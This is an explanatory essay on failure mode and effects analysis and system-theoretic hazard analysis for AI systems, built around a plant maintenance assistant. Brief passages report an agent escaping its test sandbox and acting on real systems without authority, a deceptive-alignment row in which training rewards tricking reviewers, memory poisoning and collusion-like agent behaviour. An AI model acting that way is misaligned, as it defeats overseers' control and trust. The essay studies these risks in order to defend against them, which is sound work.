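# Failure-mode analysis and systems thinking for AI and cybersecurity risk

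## What failure analysis and systems thinking mean, and what an AI-enabled system contains

Failure analysis is the engineering practice of working out how the parts of a system could fail, and what would happen if they did. Its best-known method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list each part's possible failures with their causes, effects and controls. Systems thinking starts from the connections between parts. Analysts look at which people or components control others, what feedback they receive, and how components that all work can still cause harm together. Engineers developed both approaches for missiles, aircraft and other machinery, and now apply them to systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) and to attacks on those systems. For example, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts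 several of the older methods to advanced AI models.

### Basic terms

In their handbook of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a system as a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal. They say the analyst chooses where the system ends. A traveller sees an airport as a way of getting somewhere, while a shopkeeper in the terminal sees it as a supply of customers, so the two would draw its boundary differently. For safety work, Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary to include whatever the designers can control.

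A part fails when it stops doing its job, as a torch does when the bulb burns out. A failure mode is the way it fails. A kitchen tap, for example, can stick shut, stick open or drip. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) distinguishes the failure mode from its cause with the example of a transistor whose failure mode is an open circuit and whose cause of failure is a cracked piece of silicon inside. An effect is what the failure does to everything else, and analysts usually trace it upwards in stages. When the fuse in a freezer's plug blows, the current stops, then the compressor stops, and eventually the food spoils.

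A loss is an outcome that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as an injury, a wrecked vehicle or a leak of private records. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Driving two metres behind a lorry on a motorway is a hazard because it leads to a loss if the lorry brakes hard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the terms because engineers can control only some of what leads to a loss. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, or perhaps the location of the nearest city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. Touzet and colleagues use "hazard" more broadly, for any source of risk.

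The remaining terms come from control engineering. In a control loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives information about the result, called feedback. A thermostat switches a boiler on and off, and its feedback is the room's temperature. The controller acts on its estimate of the process's state, so a thermostat on a sunny wall can leave the rest of the house cold even though every component works. An emergent property, such as a traffic jam, arises from the way components interact and doesn't belong to any single component. Leveson and Thomas consider safety an emergent property. If every airline chose its own routes and times, each flight might be well planned, but the sky over Heathrow would still be dangerous at busy times.

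### Reliability and safety

Reliability is a system's ability to do its job over a stated period under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from losses. The two often go together (an aircraft engine that stops in flight is both unreliable and unsafe), but a system can have either without the other.

A system can be safe without being reliable, as old railway signals show. A cable held the signal arm up, and if the cable broke, a weight dropped the arm to the STOP position. The signal no longer worked, but the trains stopped and nobody was in danger. Air brakes work the same way. Air pressure keeps them released, so a broken brake line applies them.

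Leveson and Thomas describe the opposite case, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. The sensors were expected to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, and the software cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. In a smaller case, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed, but the movement of Washington state's car ferries triggered it, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

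Whether "nothing failed" in these cases depends on what counts as a failure. Leveson and Thomas mean that each component met its requirements. An engineer could reply that a missing requirement is itself a design defect, and the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) lists design defects among the causes of failure. That is a fair point about the word "failure", but it does not help an analyst who checks the lander part by part and finds nothing wrong with any of them.

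Safety analysis also has to cover more than reliability analysis. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, gives the example of a leak in an engine's fuel line. A reliability analyst would normally ask whether the leak is large enough to put the engine out of tolerance. A safety analyst must also consider fire, uneven thrust, lost range, the equipment the engine drives, and whether the crew can close a valve in time.

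### Where the methods came from

FMEA came out of US military reliability work. According to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the military developed it in the 1940s and documented it in 1949 as procedure MIL-P-1629. But the Reliability Analysis Center credited NASA, and *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) notes that some writers credit Ford in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using the method before then.

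The best-known military version, MIL-STD-1629A, dates from November 1980. In it the Department of Defense paired FMEA with a criticality analysis, which ranks each failure mode by its severity and probability together; engineers call the combination FMECA. The standard states that it "does not apply to software". In the foreword, the Department wrote that probably the greatest criticism of FMECA had been its "limited use in improving designs", chiefly because analysts did the work too late and apart from the designers. The Department cancelled the standard in 1998 without replacing it, though military and space projects still use it.

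Later standards included software. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, intends its 2018 standard IEC 60812 to cover hardware, software, processes that include human action, and the interfaces between them. But Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, criticize standards that extend FMECA to software for providing no evidence to support doing so. They acknowledge that the traditional methods succeeded against the electrical and mechanical failures that caused many early launch accidents.

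Two relatives of FMEA are common in safety work. In fault tree analysis, the analyst picks one event to avoid and works down through the combinations of faults that could produce it. Boeing traces this method to Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962 and the Minuteman missile. In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), the team looks for deviations from intended operation, such as too much flow in a pipe.

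Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started instead from systems theory, which engineers and biologists developed after the Second World War for things too interconnected to study piece by piece. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. Component failures are still one kind of cause in the model. Controls in this sense include interlocks, maintenance routines, regulation, insurance and workplace culture. Engineers apply STAMP through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards in advance, and through CAST to study an accident that has already happened.

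Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, explained accidents mainly through everyday variation in how people work. In his account, people constantly adjust their work to the time, information and equipment they have. These adjustments are usually why the work succeeds, but occasionally several combine to cause an accident. His Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) maps the activities in a piece of work and how variation in one affects the others.

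### A maintenance assistant and its parts

An AI-enabled system is a model together with the data, software, tools, people and rules through which it has effects. Organisations always deploy models as part of such a system. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action. They write that no component appears to have failed in isolation.

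Suppose the assistant in their one-sentence example serves a chemical plant, where a refit has given one pump a second inlet valve. The technician closes one valve before opening the pump under Revision 3 of the procedure, but both under Revision 4. The document controller, who looks after the procedure library, has added Revision 4, but Revision 3 is still in the search index.

A technician asks the assistant how to isolate the pump. The search component returns the passage whose wording best matches the question, which happens to come from Revision 3. The model turns the passage into clear instructions, labels them the current procedure and drafts a work order. The maintenance supervisor sees that the work order cites a plant procedure and approves it. The technician closes one valve and opens the pump, which is still under pressure. The hazard is an open pump with a live supply line, and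 the loss is an injury or a chemical release.

| Part | What it does | In the maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Supplies the material the model learned from and the records it works on | General text, plus the plant's manuals and repair records |
| Model | Turns an input into an answer or a plan | The language model that writes the instructions |
| Retrieval | Searches a document store and adds what it finds to the model's input | The search component and its index, with both revisions in it |
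| Memory | Keeps information from one task to the next | Notes on earlier jobs at the same pump |
| Tools | Let the system act on other software | The work-order system |
| Permissions | Limit what the system may read and change | It may read the library and draft work orders, but not approve them |
| Human reviewers | Check the output before it has effects | The technician and the maintenance supervisor |
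| Operating organisation | Sets the rules, assigns the duties and decides on updates | The plant's operator, including the document controller and the engineering manager who owns the assistant |

An agent is an AI system that plans several steps and acts through software tools. The assistant would become a more powerful agent if the plant let it approve work orders or order spare parts without asking anyone.

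The word "appears" matters in Pan and colleagues' description. If nobody at the plant ever required the search component to leave out old revisions, it met its specification. It is harder to argue that the model worked correctly, because nothing in the retrieved passage showed that the procedure was current, and elsewhere in the same paper Pan and colleagues class unsupported statements by a model as component failures. One could therefore say that a component did fail and that nobody was in a position to notice. An intruder who deliberately put Revision 3 back into the index would create the same hazard, with every component behaving as before.

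### How it differs from ordinary software

A model's behaviour comes from training on data, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually explain what each piece is for. Touzet and colleagues describe developers as growing their models, with no complete blueprint of the internal logic. This makes any method that begins with a list of parts harder to apply. An engineer can list a pump's parts from a drawing. For the assistant, she can list the search index, the work-order system and the other components around the model, but the model itself has no labelled parts inside.

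A language model's outputs also vary between runs. Rising and Leveson argue that software is pure design, so it does not fail as hardware does, and certainly not at random. A language model does not wear out either, but it can answer the same question differently on two runs because the software that runs it usually draws each next word from a range of likely ones. Pan and colleagues therefore want testers to report how often every trial in a repeated set succeeds. That rate can be far below the average success rate. If an assistant gives the right procedure 90 per cent of the time, and its runs are independent, it will get all ten right in only about 35 per cent of ten-run sets (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

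The final answer alone is also not enough to judge the assistant by. The assistant can give the right procedure after using a tool unsafely, for example by reading confidential files along the way. If it cannot tell which revision is current and refers the technician to the supervisor, Pan and colleagues count that as reliable behaviour, even though the question is left unanswered.

The plant may also switch to a newer model, reword the standing instructions or load new manuals, and any of these changes may invalidate earlier test results. Pan and colleagues ask operators to record each change and retest whatever it affects. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. Leveson and Thomas recount an avionics case in which one aircraft system sends others the signal "flaps extended". Engineers could compute that signal from the position of either the flaps or the pilot's lever, and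 could switch between them without changing the document that defines the interface. Because the flaps may take five to ten seconds to reach their position, the switch would change when the other systems receive the signal, and the designers of those systems might never hear of it. A new language model can change every answer at once, and nobody can list all the differences.

### What is in dispute

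Engineers in this field also use AI models as tools, to predict breakdowns and extract information from failure reports. Pan and colleagues call this "AI for reliability" and distinguish it from the "reliability of AI", where the AI-enabled system is the subject of the analysis. The arguments that follow concern the reliability of AI.

Supporters of FMEA think analysts should still begin by listing the ways parts can fail, as long as the list includes parts such as memory and permissions. Leveson and those who use her methods would begin with how the system is controlled, and they apply the same analysis to deliberate attacks. Others look for responsibilities that nobody holds, or for daily practice that has drifted from the written rules. These groups disagree about where harm from AI systems comes from, whether anyone can score its likelihood, how much each kind of analysis finds, and whether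 developers will do the analysis and keep it current.

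## The case for failure mode and effects analysis

Most of the work in an FMEA is filling in a worksheet. Engineers who apply the method to AI have mostly kept the traditional procedure and added new kinds of entries.

### The procedure, step by step

ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide from an American society for quality professionals, recommends starting with a team from several departments, because people in each know things the others don't. For the maintenance assistant, the team might include a technician, the maintenance supervisor, the document controller, the engineering manager and someone from the company that supplied the model. They agree on a boundary, then write down the function of each part inside it as a verb followed by a noun.

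The wording of a function affects which failures the team records. If the team writes "find passages" for the search component, a search that returns Revision 3 has worked, and nobody will record a failure. If they write "find the current procedure", the same search has failed. ASQ advises teams to rewrite a function in more detail when the failure modes listed under it don't show a loss of that function.

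Analysts next identify each part's failure modes. In its 1980 standard, the Department of Defense prompted them to consider whether a part could operate too early, fail to start on time, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output, or produce a degraded output. Analysts then add any failure modes specific to the system. Applying the six prompts to the assistant's eight parts gives 48 questions. Some don't apply (a repair record cannot start too early), but "fail to stop" helps analysts see that the assistant could keep resubmitting a work order that has already gone through.

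The team then traces the effects of each mode upwards. When the search returns Revision 3, the local effect is a wrong passage in the model's input. One level up, the effect is a wrong work order, and the end effect is a technician opening a pressurized pump. The team also looks for causes. In this example, the cause is an upload routine that adds new revisions to the index without removing old ones. Finally, the team records the existing controls, which are any measures that prevent or reveal the failure.

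The team then gives each row three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the worst effect is. Occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection measures how likely the existing controls are to miss it, so a high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN). It then chooses an action for each row that needs one, gives the action an owner, and rates the row again afterwards.

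The worksheet below has three rows for the maintenance assistant. All the entries and ratings are illustrative.

| Part and function | Failure mode and cause | Worst effect | Existing control | S × O × D = RPN | Action and owner | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: find the current procedure | Returns a superseded procedure, because uploads leave old revisions in the index | Technician opens a pump under pressure | Supervisor reads the work order | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 | Check the revision number against the library's current list (document controller) | 9 × 4 × 2 = 72 |
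| Model: restate the steps | Leaves out a step, because it shortens a long passage | Technician opens a pump that still holds chemical | Technician knows the job | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 | Copy the steps word for word (engineering manager) | 9 × 1 × 6 = 54 |
| Work-order system: file one draft per job | Files a draft twice, because the assistant retries after a time-out | Supervisor loses a few minutes | Supervisor notices the duplicate | 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 | None | 24 |

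The revision check changes only the detection rating. The search still returns Revision 3 as often as before, and a pressurised pump is just as dangerous, but the error is now easy to catch. If the document controller deleted Revision 3 from the index, the occurrence rating would fall instead. Copying the steps word for word also lowers the occurrence rating, since it gives the model fewer chances to drop a step.

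Teams often set a threshold for action. In a tablet-packaging example from ASQ, the manufacturer found four failure modes with RPNs above 125 and brought all of them below it. By the same rule, the plant would act on the first two rows but not the third. Engineers dispute how meaningful the multiplied score is, however. The Department of Defense also required contractors to either carry out each recommended action or document why they had not.

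The illustrative figures are similar to published ones. A worksheet in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* treats the AI system as a step in a clinic's workflow. A faulty prediction from a model that is not robust gets an occurrence of 3, a severity of 8 and a detection rating of 10, for an RPN of 240. A faulty prediction from failed hardware gets 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, because hardware seldom fails and staff would almost certainly notice. For the next step, the worksheet lists the faulty output as a cause of misinterpretation by the clinician, with an RPN of 120. An FMEA can thus trace a problem from one part of the system to another.

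### Four levels of AI failure

Pan and colleagues designed a version for AI-enabled systems, called AI-FMEA. They sort failures into four levels so that the team looks beyond the model. The plant examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example at the plant | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | A wrong prediction, an unsupported statement, a failed search | The search returns Revision 3 | Source checks, monitoring for drift |
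| Operational loop | The agent skips a check, trusts old memory, or keeps retrying | The assistant drafts the work order before the revision check has finished | Validators, rollback, escalation to a person |
| Agent conduct | The agent acts outside its authority, or breaks rules on privacy or honesty | The assistant approves its own draft | Narrow permissions, independent gates, a kill switch |
| Network and governance | Several agents, or the people in charge of them, lose information or control | A second assistant summarises the procedure and drops a warning | Independent verification, circuit breakers |

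Loop failures and conduct failures are easy to confuse. An agent has a loop failure when it skips its checks or fails to stop when it should, and a conduct failure when it does something nobody authorised. An assistant could run every check correctly and still read a confidential file it wasn't authorised to open.

One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which an agent escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The agent found a network route out (component), continued past the boundary (loop) and affected real systems without authority (conduct), while the people running the test had weak oversight of it (governance). The operators could fix the open route and the weak oversight without changing the model, but an analyst who recorded only "the model misbehaved" would miss both.

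Pan and colleagues recommend governing an agent's conduct with a written operating procedure, like the one a plant gives a junior operator, that lists permitted tools, prohibited actions and conditions for asking for help. They would not rely on the agent to follow it, so the agent's operator has to turn the procedure into permissions and gates that the agent cannot waive.

The AI-FMEA itself is a table of twelve failure modes with their causes, detection signals and controls. Five of them show how it works.

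Drift is a gradual mismatch between what the model learned and the conditions in which it is now used, for instance after the plant changes its equipment or documents. One signal is a rising error rate on sentinel cases, which are fixed questions with known answers. The document controller could ask the assistant the same twenty questions every Monday. If the score falls, the plant re-evaluates the assistant and sends doubtful requests to a person in the meantime.

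Tool failure covers time-outs and changes to the software that an agent calls. Signs may include a jump in tool errors or an agent taking more steps than usual to finish a job. A circuit breaker, which cuts off a tool after repeated errors, stops the agent from continuing to call a broken work-order system.

In the table, "zombie memory" means stored information that should have been deleted. Suppose that before the refit, the assistant saved a note that the pump has one inlet valve. The assistant may repeat this outdated claim for months, and the repetition is a sign of the failure. The controls include expiry dates, a veto when a note contradicts a current document, and a record of what staff have deleted. The table lists memory poisoning in the same row because an attacker could plant the same false note.

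Unsafe actions come from ambiguous instructions, excess permissions, a mistaken target or having no way to undo a change. An attempt to read a password or delete records is a warning sign. The controls are narrow permissions, a separate gate that checks each action, human confirmation and rollback.

Agents can lose information when each one summarises the previous one's work. Pan and colleagues recommend passing on structured fields and excerpts from the original source, and reducing the number of handoffs. They also recommend checking each consequential action against the original authorisation, because a summary can blur permissions as well as facts.

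Most of these rows are specific enough to act on, but they have no ratings or owners. A plant that adopted the table would have to add both.

### What happens after a failure

A worksheet written before launch contains predictions, and operators need some way to correct them. For this, reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff report each failure in a standard form, and engineers find the cause, make a repair, then check whether the failure became rarer. For AI-enabled systems, Pan and colleagues count retraining, a reworded policy or a tighter permission as repairs. If the plant adds a revision check in May, it should compare superseded procedures per thousand requests before and after May, and use the result to correct the worksheet's ratings.

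The comparison needs a measure of exposure, meaning how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with 479 disengagements, in which self-driving test cars left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, with 224, while Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so they disengaged 0.083 times per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox's.

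To see whether each company was improving, they fitted a simple growth model:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the company's starting rate and β is the trend. When β is negative, e^β is below 1 and the rate per mile falls each month. For Cruise, e^β was 0.930, a fall of about 7 per cent a month, and for Pony AI it was 0.864. Waymo's estimate was 0.979, but the uncertainty was too large to distinguish it from no change, and Zoox's rate was flat. Pan and colleagues conclude that Cruise and Pony AI had measurably improved and that Waymo should simply keep monitoring.

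Disengagements are an imperfect measure, since a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. But the example shows that a working correction loop requires a record of use as well as failures, which operators of AI agents mostly lack. They would need to log tool calls or hours of work along with each failure, and Pan and colleagues found no field repository that does this.

FMEA can also help people handle the many alarms a running system produces. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested this on an early-stage AI system for checking financial documents. They ran the system on document sets for 120 fictional companies, and on second versions of 100 of those sets with one planted error each, for a total of 220 runs. Their monitors produced 10,453 findings. A rule based on FMEA severity classes sent the 243 most severe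 findings to people and left the rest to automatic tracking.

That saving is large, but three details make it less impressive. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from stray files in the test set-up and had nothing to do with the AI system. The rule also rated only severity, not probability. And 10,057 of the findings that no person would review came from a single serious defect, in which the system read every document as an invoice, yet the rule classed each of them as marginal. An operator who sorts findings one at a time can therefore miss a serious defect that produces thousands of identical findings.

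### Applying FMEA to the making of a model

A trained model has no labelled parts to list, but an analyst can list the steps used to build it. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply process FMEA, the version that factories use for production lines, to eleven steps of machine learning. The steps run from requesting and collecting data, through training and tuning, to deployment and feedback from the field. Several of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, an autonomous-vehicle company, and SAE, the vehicle engineers' society, published the paper in April 2025.

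In the fifth step, preprocessing, for example, engineers clean the raw data and put it into a form the model can learn from. The template lists the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing" and uses guide words to prompt engineers for causes. The guide word "missing" prompts them to consider poor handling of missing values. If a radar drops some readings and the software fills the gaps with zeros, the model will learn from objects that appear to be zero metres away. The recommended practice is a standard cleaning procedure that all engineers follow.

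"Incorrect" leads to wrong scaling, as when one sensor records metres and another feet, and the template recommends automated data-preparation tools. "Too little" leads to poorly chosen features (the quantities the model learns from), and the template recommends documenting every transformation. The team then adds its own severity, occurrence and detection ratings, further actions and an owner.

Some of these pairings are loose. A record of transformations will help an engineer find a bad feature but won't supply a better one, and an automated tool may quickly repeat a wrong unit. Schmitt and colleagues expect teams to tailor the entries, so the template is best read as a starting list. Its strength is that it has teams look for faults before training ends. After that, the zeros from the radar are part of the model's behaviour, and nobody can isolate them.

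ML FMEA's developers acknowledged in 2025 that the method still needed a proof of concept. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and now calls the method proven. It adds a step for constructing the correct answers or rewards that a model learns from, and a "Step Zero" in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards for the whole system. It also rewrites the rating criteria, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. The applications show that teams can use the method, but measuring its benefit would require comparing those teams with others that did not use it.

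Earlier adaptations were narrower. In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) rated fairness failures for particular groups of users, defining fairness as satisfying each group's claims in proportion. If a voice interface often misheard one group of technicians, the analysis would include a row for that group. In *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 sources on the two methods for systems with AI and called for more evidence from evaluations.

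*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) starts with the car industry's list of seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. The paper adds "early" and applies the list to a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. Some of the original categories do not fit this system. Reading a 50 sign as 80 is not an excessive function in the way an overheating motor is, so the paper classes any misreading of a sign as a partial function.

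### Why supporters prefer it

An FMEA makes a team examine the dull parts of a system. In the plant example, the injury begins in the upload routine for the procedure library. Few people on a project like the maintenance assistant would volunteer to spend an hour on that routine, because they naturally worry about the language model. The worksheet has a line for the routine anyway, and if the team leaves something out, the gap is visible. The Department of Defense required contractors to list the items they had omitted, with reasons.

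FMEA cannot guarantee that a team will find every potential failure mode, although SAE (2026) promises this in its new FMEA standard. The worksheet ensures that someone examines each part, but that person may still miss a problem. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, recommends the method for AI because it is easy to use and can be applied early, but warns that the quality of the result is limited by the team's expertise.

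The worksheet also turns a general concern into specific work. "The assistant may give wrong instructions" is true of every assistant and too vague to act on. Each row of the worksheet lists a cause, a signal and the person responsible. The detection column is especially useful for AI because it requires the team to consider how they would know the failure had happened, and a fluent wrong answer is hard to notice.

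Failure mode and effects analysis can cover even a speculative failure. Touzet and colleagues fill in a row for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The row lists the part as training on people's judgements of the model's outputs, the cause as that training rewarding outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect as harmful action that nobody asked for. They rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, which would be a 10 on the ten-point scale. The row shows that ordinary review cannot serve as the control, although it does not help anyone find such a model.

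Engineers and auditors in the car, aircraft, medical and defence industries are also already familiar with FMEA worksheets. Schmitt and colleagues argue that a safety professional can use one to identify the high risks and missing controls without first learning a new method. The worksheet can go into a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough for its use. After a failure in the field, the team can check which entry was wrong or absent. Perhaps the most practical argument for FMEA is that a developer with no safety analysis at all could start next week.

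### Whether a list can include interactions

Critics say that a list of parts misses harm that arises from interactions between them. They can cite the Department of Defense's procedure, which told analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system while tracing its effects. Even CSIRO, which recommends FMEA, says the method cannot detect complex system-level failures because it works from the bottom up.

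Listing every combination of failures is impractical. Thirty failure modes make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and no team will discuss them all. Such a list would also not help when every part meets its specification, because there would be no failures to combine.

Supporters reply that a row need not describe a part. In the same 1980 standard, the Department of Defense asked for "item and interface failure modes". It also told analysts to consider a second failure whenever the first would go undetected, and to identify multiple failures that could be catastrophic. Pan and colleagues include handoffs and conduct among their failure modes. Schmitt and colleagues include the possibility that integration will hide a model's failures and introduce new ones.

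This reply is good but limited. The assistant has eight parts, which make at most 28 pairs, and many of those pairs never exchange anything. A team could write "passes on the text without its revision status" for the link between the search component and the model. That row is better than the first one in the worksheet above because it explains why the model could not tell an old procedure from a new one, and it suggests attaching the revision number to every passage as a remedy.

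The experiment by Boston and colleagues shows how ordinary such defects can be. Their system identified each document's type on arrival but did not pass it to the next stage, so the system read everything as an invoice. Another component was supposed to compare related documents but received none. The system reported none of the 100 planted errors, and the monitors' findings looked the same with and without those errors. Each defect would fit in one row of a worksheet. But Boston and colleagues knew about both defects before they began, so the experiment does not show that an FMEA team would have found them.

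Whoever writes an interface row has to know what should cross the interface. A team that doesn't think of revision status will write only "passes on the text", just as it might write "find passages" for the search. The prompts help less here because they were designed for outputs that are late, absent or weak, and the text that reached the model was none of these.

The reply is weakest for groups of agents. Pan and colleagues include a row for harmful collective behaviour and list conformity, deadlock and collusion-like patterns as its signals. These patterns result from many exchanges between agents, but the row does not show which exchanges produce them. Its advice to preserve dissent among agents is sensible, but a team still has to work out where dissent would be lost. The usual safeguard of adding a second agent to check the first is also doubtful if both use the same model and tend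 to fail together.

Schmitt and colleagues partly concede the critics' point with "Step Zero", in which teams analyse the hazards of the whole system before listing any failures. They accept that the list needs outside direction. Leveson's analysis also starts from system hazards.

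## The case for analysing control rather than failure

Leveson begins with hazards because, in her view, accidents happen when nothing enforces the limits on how a system may behave. In her accident model, STAMP, she calls these limits safety constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and a chemical plant must never release toxic substances. A broken part can violate a constraint, but so can working parts if their designers never settled who or what would enforce it.

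Leveson and Thomas argue that the older methods depend on two assumptions that used to be roughly true: each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and no feedback loops connect the parts. Engineers need both assumptions to study parts one at a time and then combine the results. This approach works for weight, because the pieces of an engine weigh the same on the bench as in the aircraft, and it works well enough for many electromechanical systems. They think it stops working once software and people make many of the decisions.

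### An accident with no broken part

One of their examples is a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown, but they are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's software blocks them until switches on the landing gear register its weight. The Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, a little later than usual, and the switches did not activate. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as they always had. With little runway left, they quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. Because the reversers had not deployed, the power drove the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

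The software followed its rule, and the pilots did what would have slowed the aircraft if the reversers had deployed. But the pilots were wrong about the reversers, and nothing enforced the constraint "no high engine power during braking unless the reversers have deployed". Dobbe (2022) summarises Leveson's view that operators' errors come from the environment they work in, so engineers have to change that environment to reduce them, including in cases like this one that a critic might call pilot error.

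A smaller case from the same handbook shows how much feedback matters. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight downward pitch that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they pressed the brakes harder and longer than necessary. The best remedy was to correct the software, rather than train the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

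### Losses and hazards

STPA turns this view of accidents into a procedure with four steps. In the first, stakeholders decide which losses they want to prevent. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) applies the method to an AI system that shortlists job applicants, and includes lost fairness and lost reputation among the losses. For the maintenance assistant, an injury (L-1) and a chemical release (L-2) are enough.

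The analysts then write down the hazards that lead to those losses:

- H-1: A pump is open while a supply line to it is live.
- H-2: A leaking pump stays in service.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list of hazards to about seven to ten entries and leaving individual components out of it. "The search returns an old procedure" does not belong on the list, because it is only one possible cause of H-1 and would draw attention away from the others. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "no pump may be open while a supply line to it is live". They also write constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if a pump is open on a live line, staff must be able to detect it and stop the flow. The analysts do not yet decide how to meet these constraints.

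### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure, with each controller above what it controls. Downward arrows represent commands, and upward arrows represent feedback.

At the plant, the pump and its valves are at the bottom of the control hierarchy. The technician operates them and gets feedback from the gauges. Above the technician, the maintenance supervisor controls the work by approving or rejecting work orders, and sees the drafts before the job and the completed orders afterwards. The assistant writes those drafts within permissions and standing instructions set by the engineering manager, who receives reports of its errors. The document controller maintains the procedure library and search index that the assistant uses as its sources.

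Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback each controller needs by starting with a responsibility, asking what the controller must know to carry it out, and then asking where that knowledge would come from. The supervisor is responsible for approving only orders that isolate a pump completely, which requires knowing how many inlet valves the pump has and whether the order follows the current procedure. The plant's drawings could supply the first fact and the library the second, but the supervisor receives only the assistant's draft, so the analysts have found a gap before listing any dangerous commands.

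An arrow means only that a command or a report can travel that way. The technician may start a job without approval, and the engineering manager's error reports may never arrive. The later steps deal with both possibilities.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to ask how each command could lead to a hazard. The table below does this for the supervisor's approval of a work order, which stays in force until the supervisor withdraws it or the job ends.

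| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor does not approve an order to repair a leaking pump | H-2 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The supervisor approves an order that closes one inlet valve on a pump that has two | H-1 |
| Given at the wrong time | The supervisor approves an order to open a pump before the control room has taken it out of service | H-1 |
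| In force for the wrong duration | The supervisor leaves an approval in force after a refit has added a second inlet valve | H-1 |

Each entry needs a context, because approving a work order is usually the right thing to do. The context has to describe the real state of the plant, so "The supervisor approves an order that they wrongly believe is current" would be incorrect. A mistaken belief is a cause and belongs in the fourth step.

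The last row adds a case that the revision check from the FMEA worksheet would miss. Suppose the supervisor approves an order on Monday, when the pump has one inlet valve and Revision 3 is the current procedure. A crew refits the pump on Wednesday, and the technician carries out the order on Friday. The order would pass the check because the procedure was current when the assistant retrieved it. The plant also needs a rule that suspends open orders whenever someone changes the procedure behind them. An FMEA team could have reached the same rule by applying the old "fail to stop" prompt to the supervisor, but the STPA table leads to it more directly.

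Duration matters only for commands that last. If the plant's software had separate commands for giving and withdrawing approval, the analyst would record the same problem as a withdrawal that comes too late. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts. An analyst who has never heard of the refit will not write the second or fourth row.

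### Loss scenarios and a design requirement

In the fourth step, analysts explain how each unsafe control action could happen. In the second row, for example, a competent supervisor might approve an order that leaves a valve open because the supervisor's process model is wrong. The supervisor believes the order follows the current procedure because the language model labelled the draft "current procedure" without evidence. The library holds the correct status, but no feedback path brings it to the supervisor, who is therefore checking the assistant's work using only what the assistant has supplied.

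The work-order system must therefore read the procedure's revision status directly from the library, show it to the supervisor, and block approval if the status is superseded or unknown. A tester can check this by submitting an order based on Revision 3. The FMEA worksheet recommended a similar check, but STPA adds the requirement that the information reach the supervisor by a route that bypasses the model.

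Analysts also look for scenarios in which a controller's safe command has no effect. For example, the supervisor might reject the order after the technician has started following the steps on the screen. The plant could have the assistant withhold those steps until the supervisor approves the order. The plant could also require the technician to confirm that the pump is at zero pressure before opening it, which would help in scenarios no analyst has thought of.

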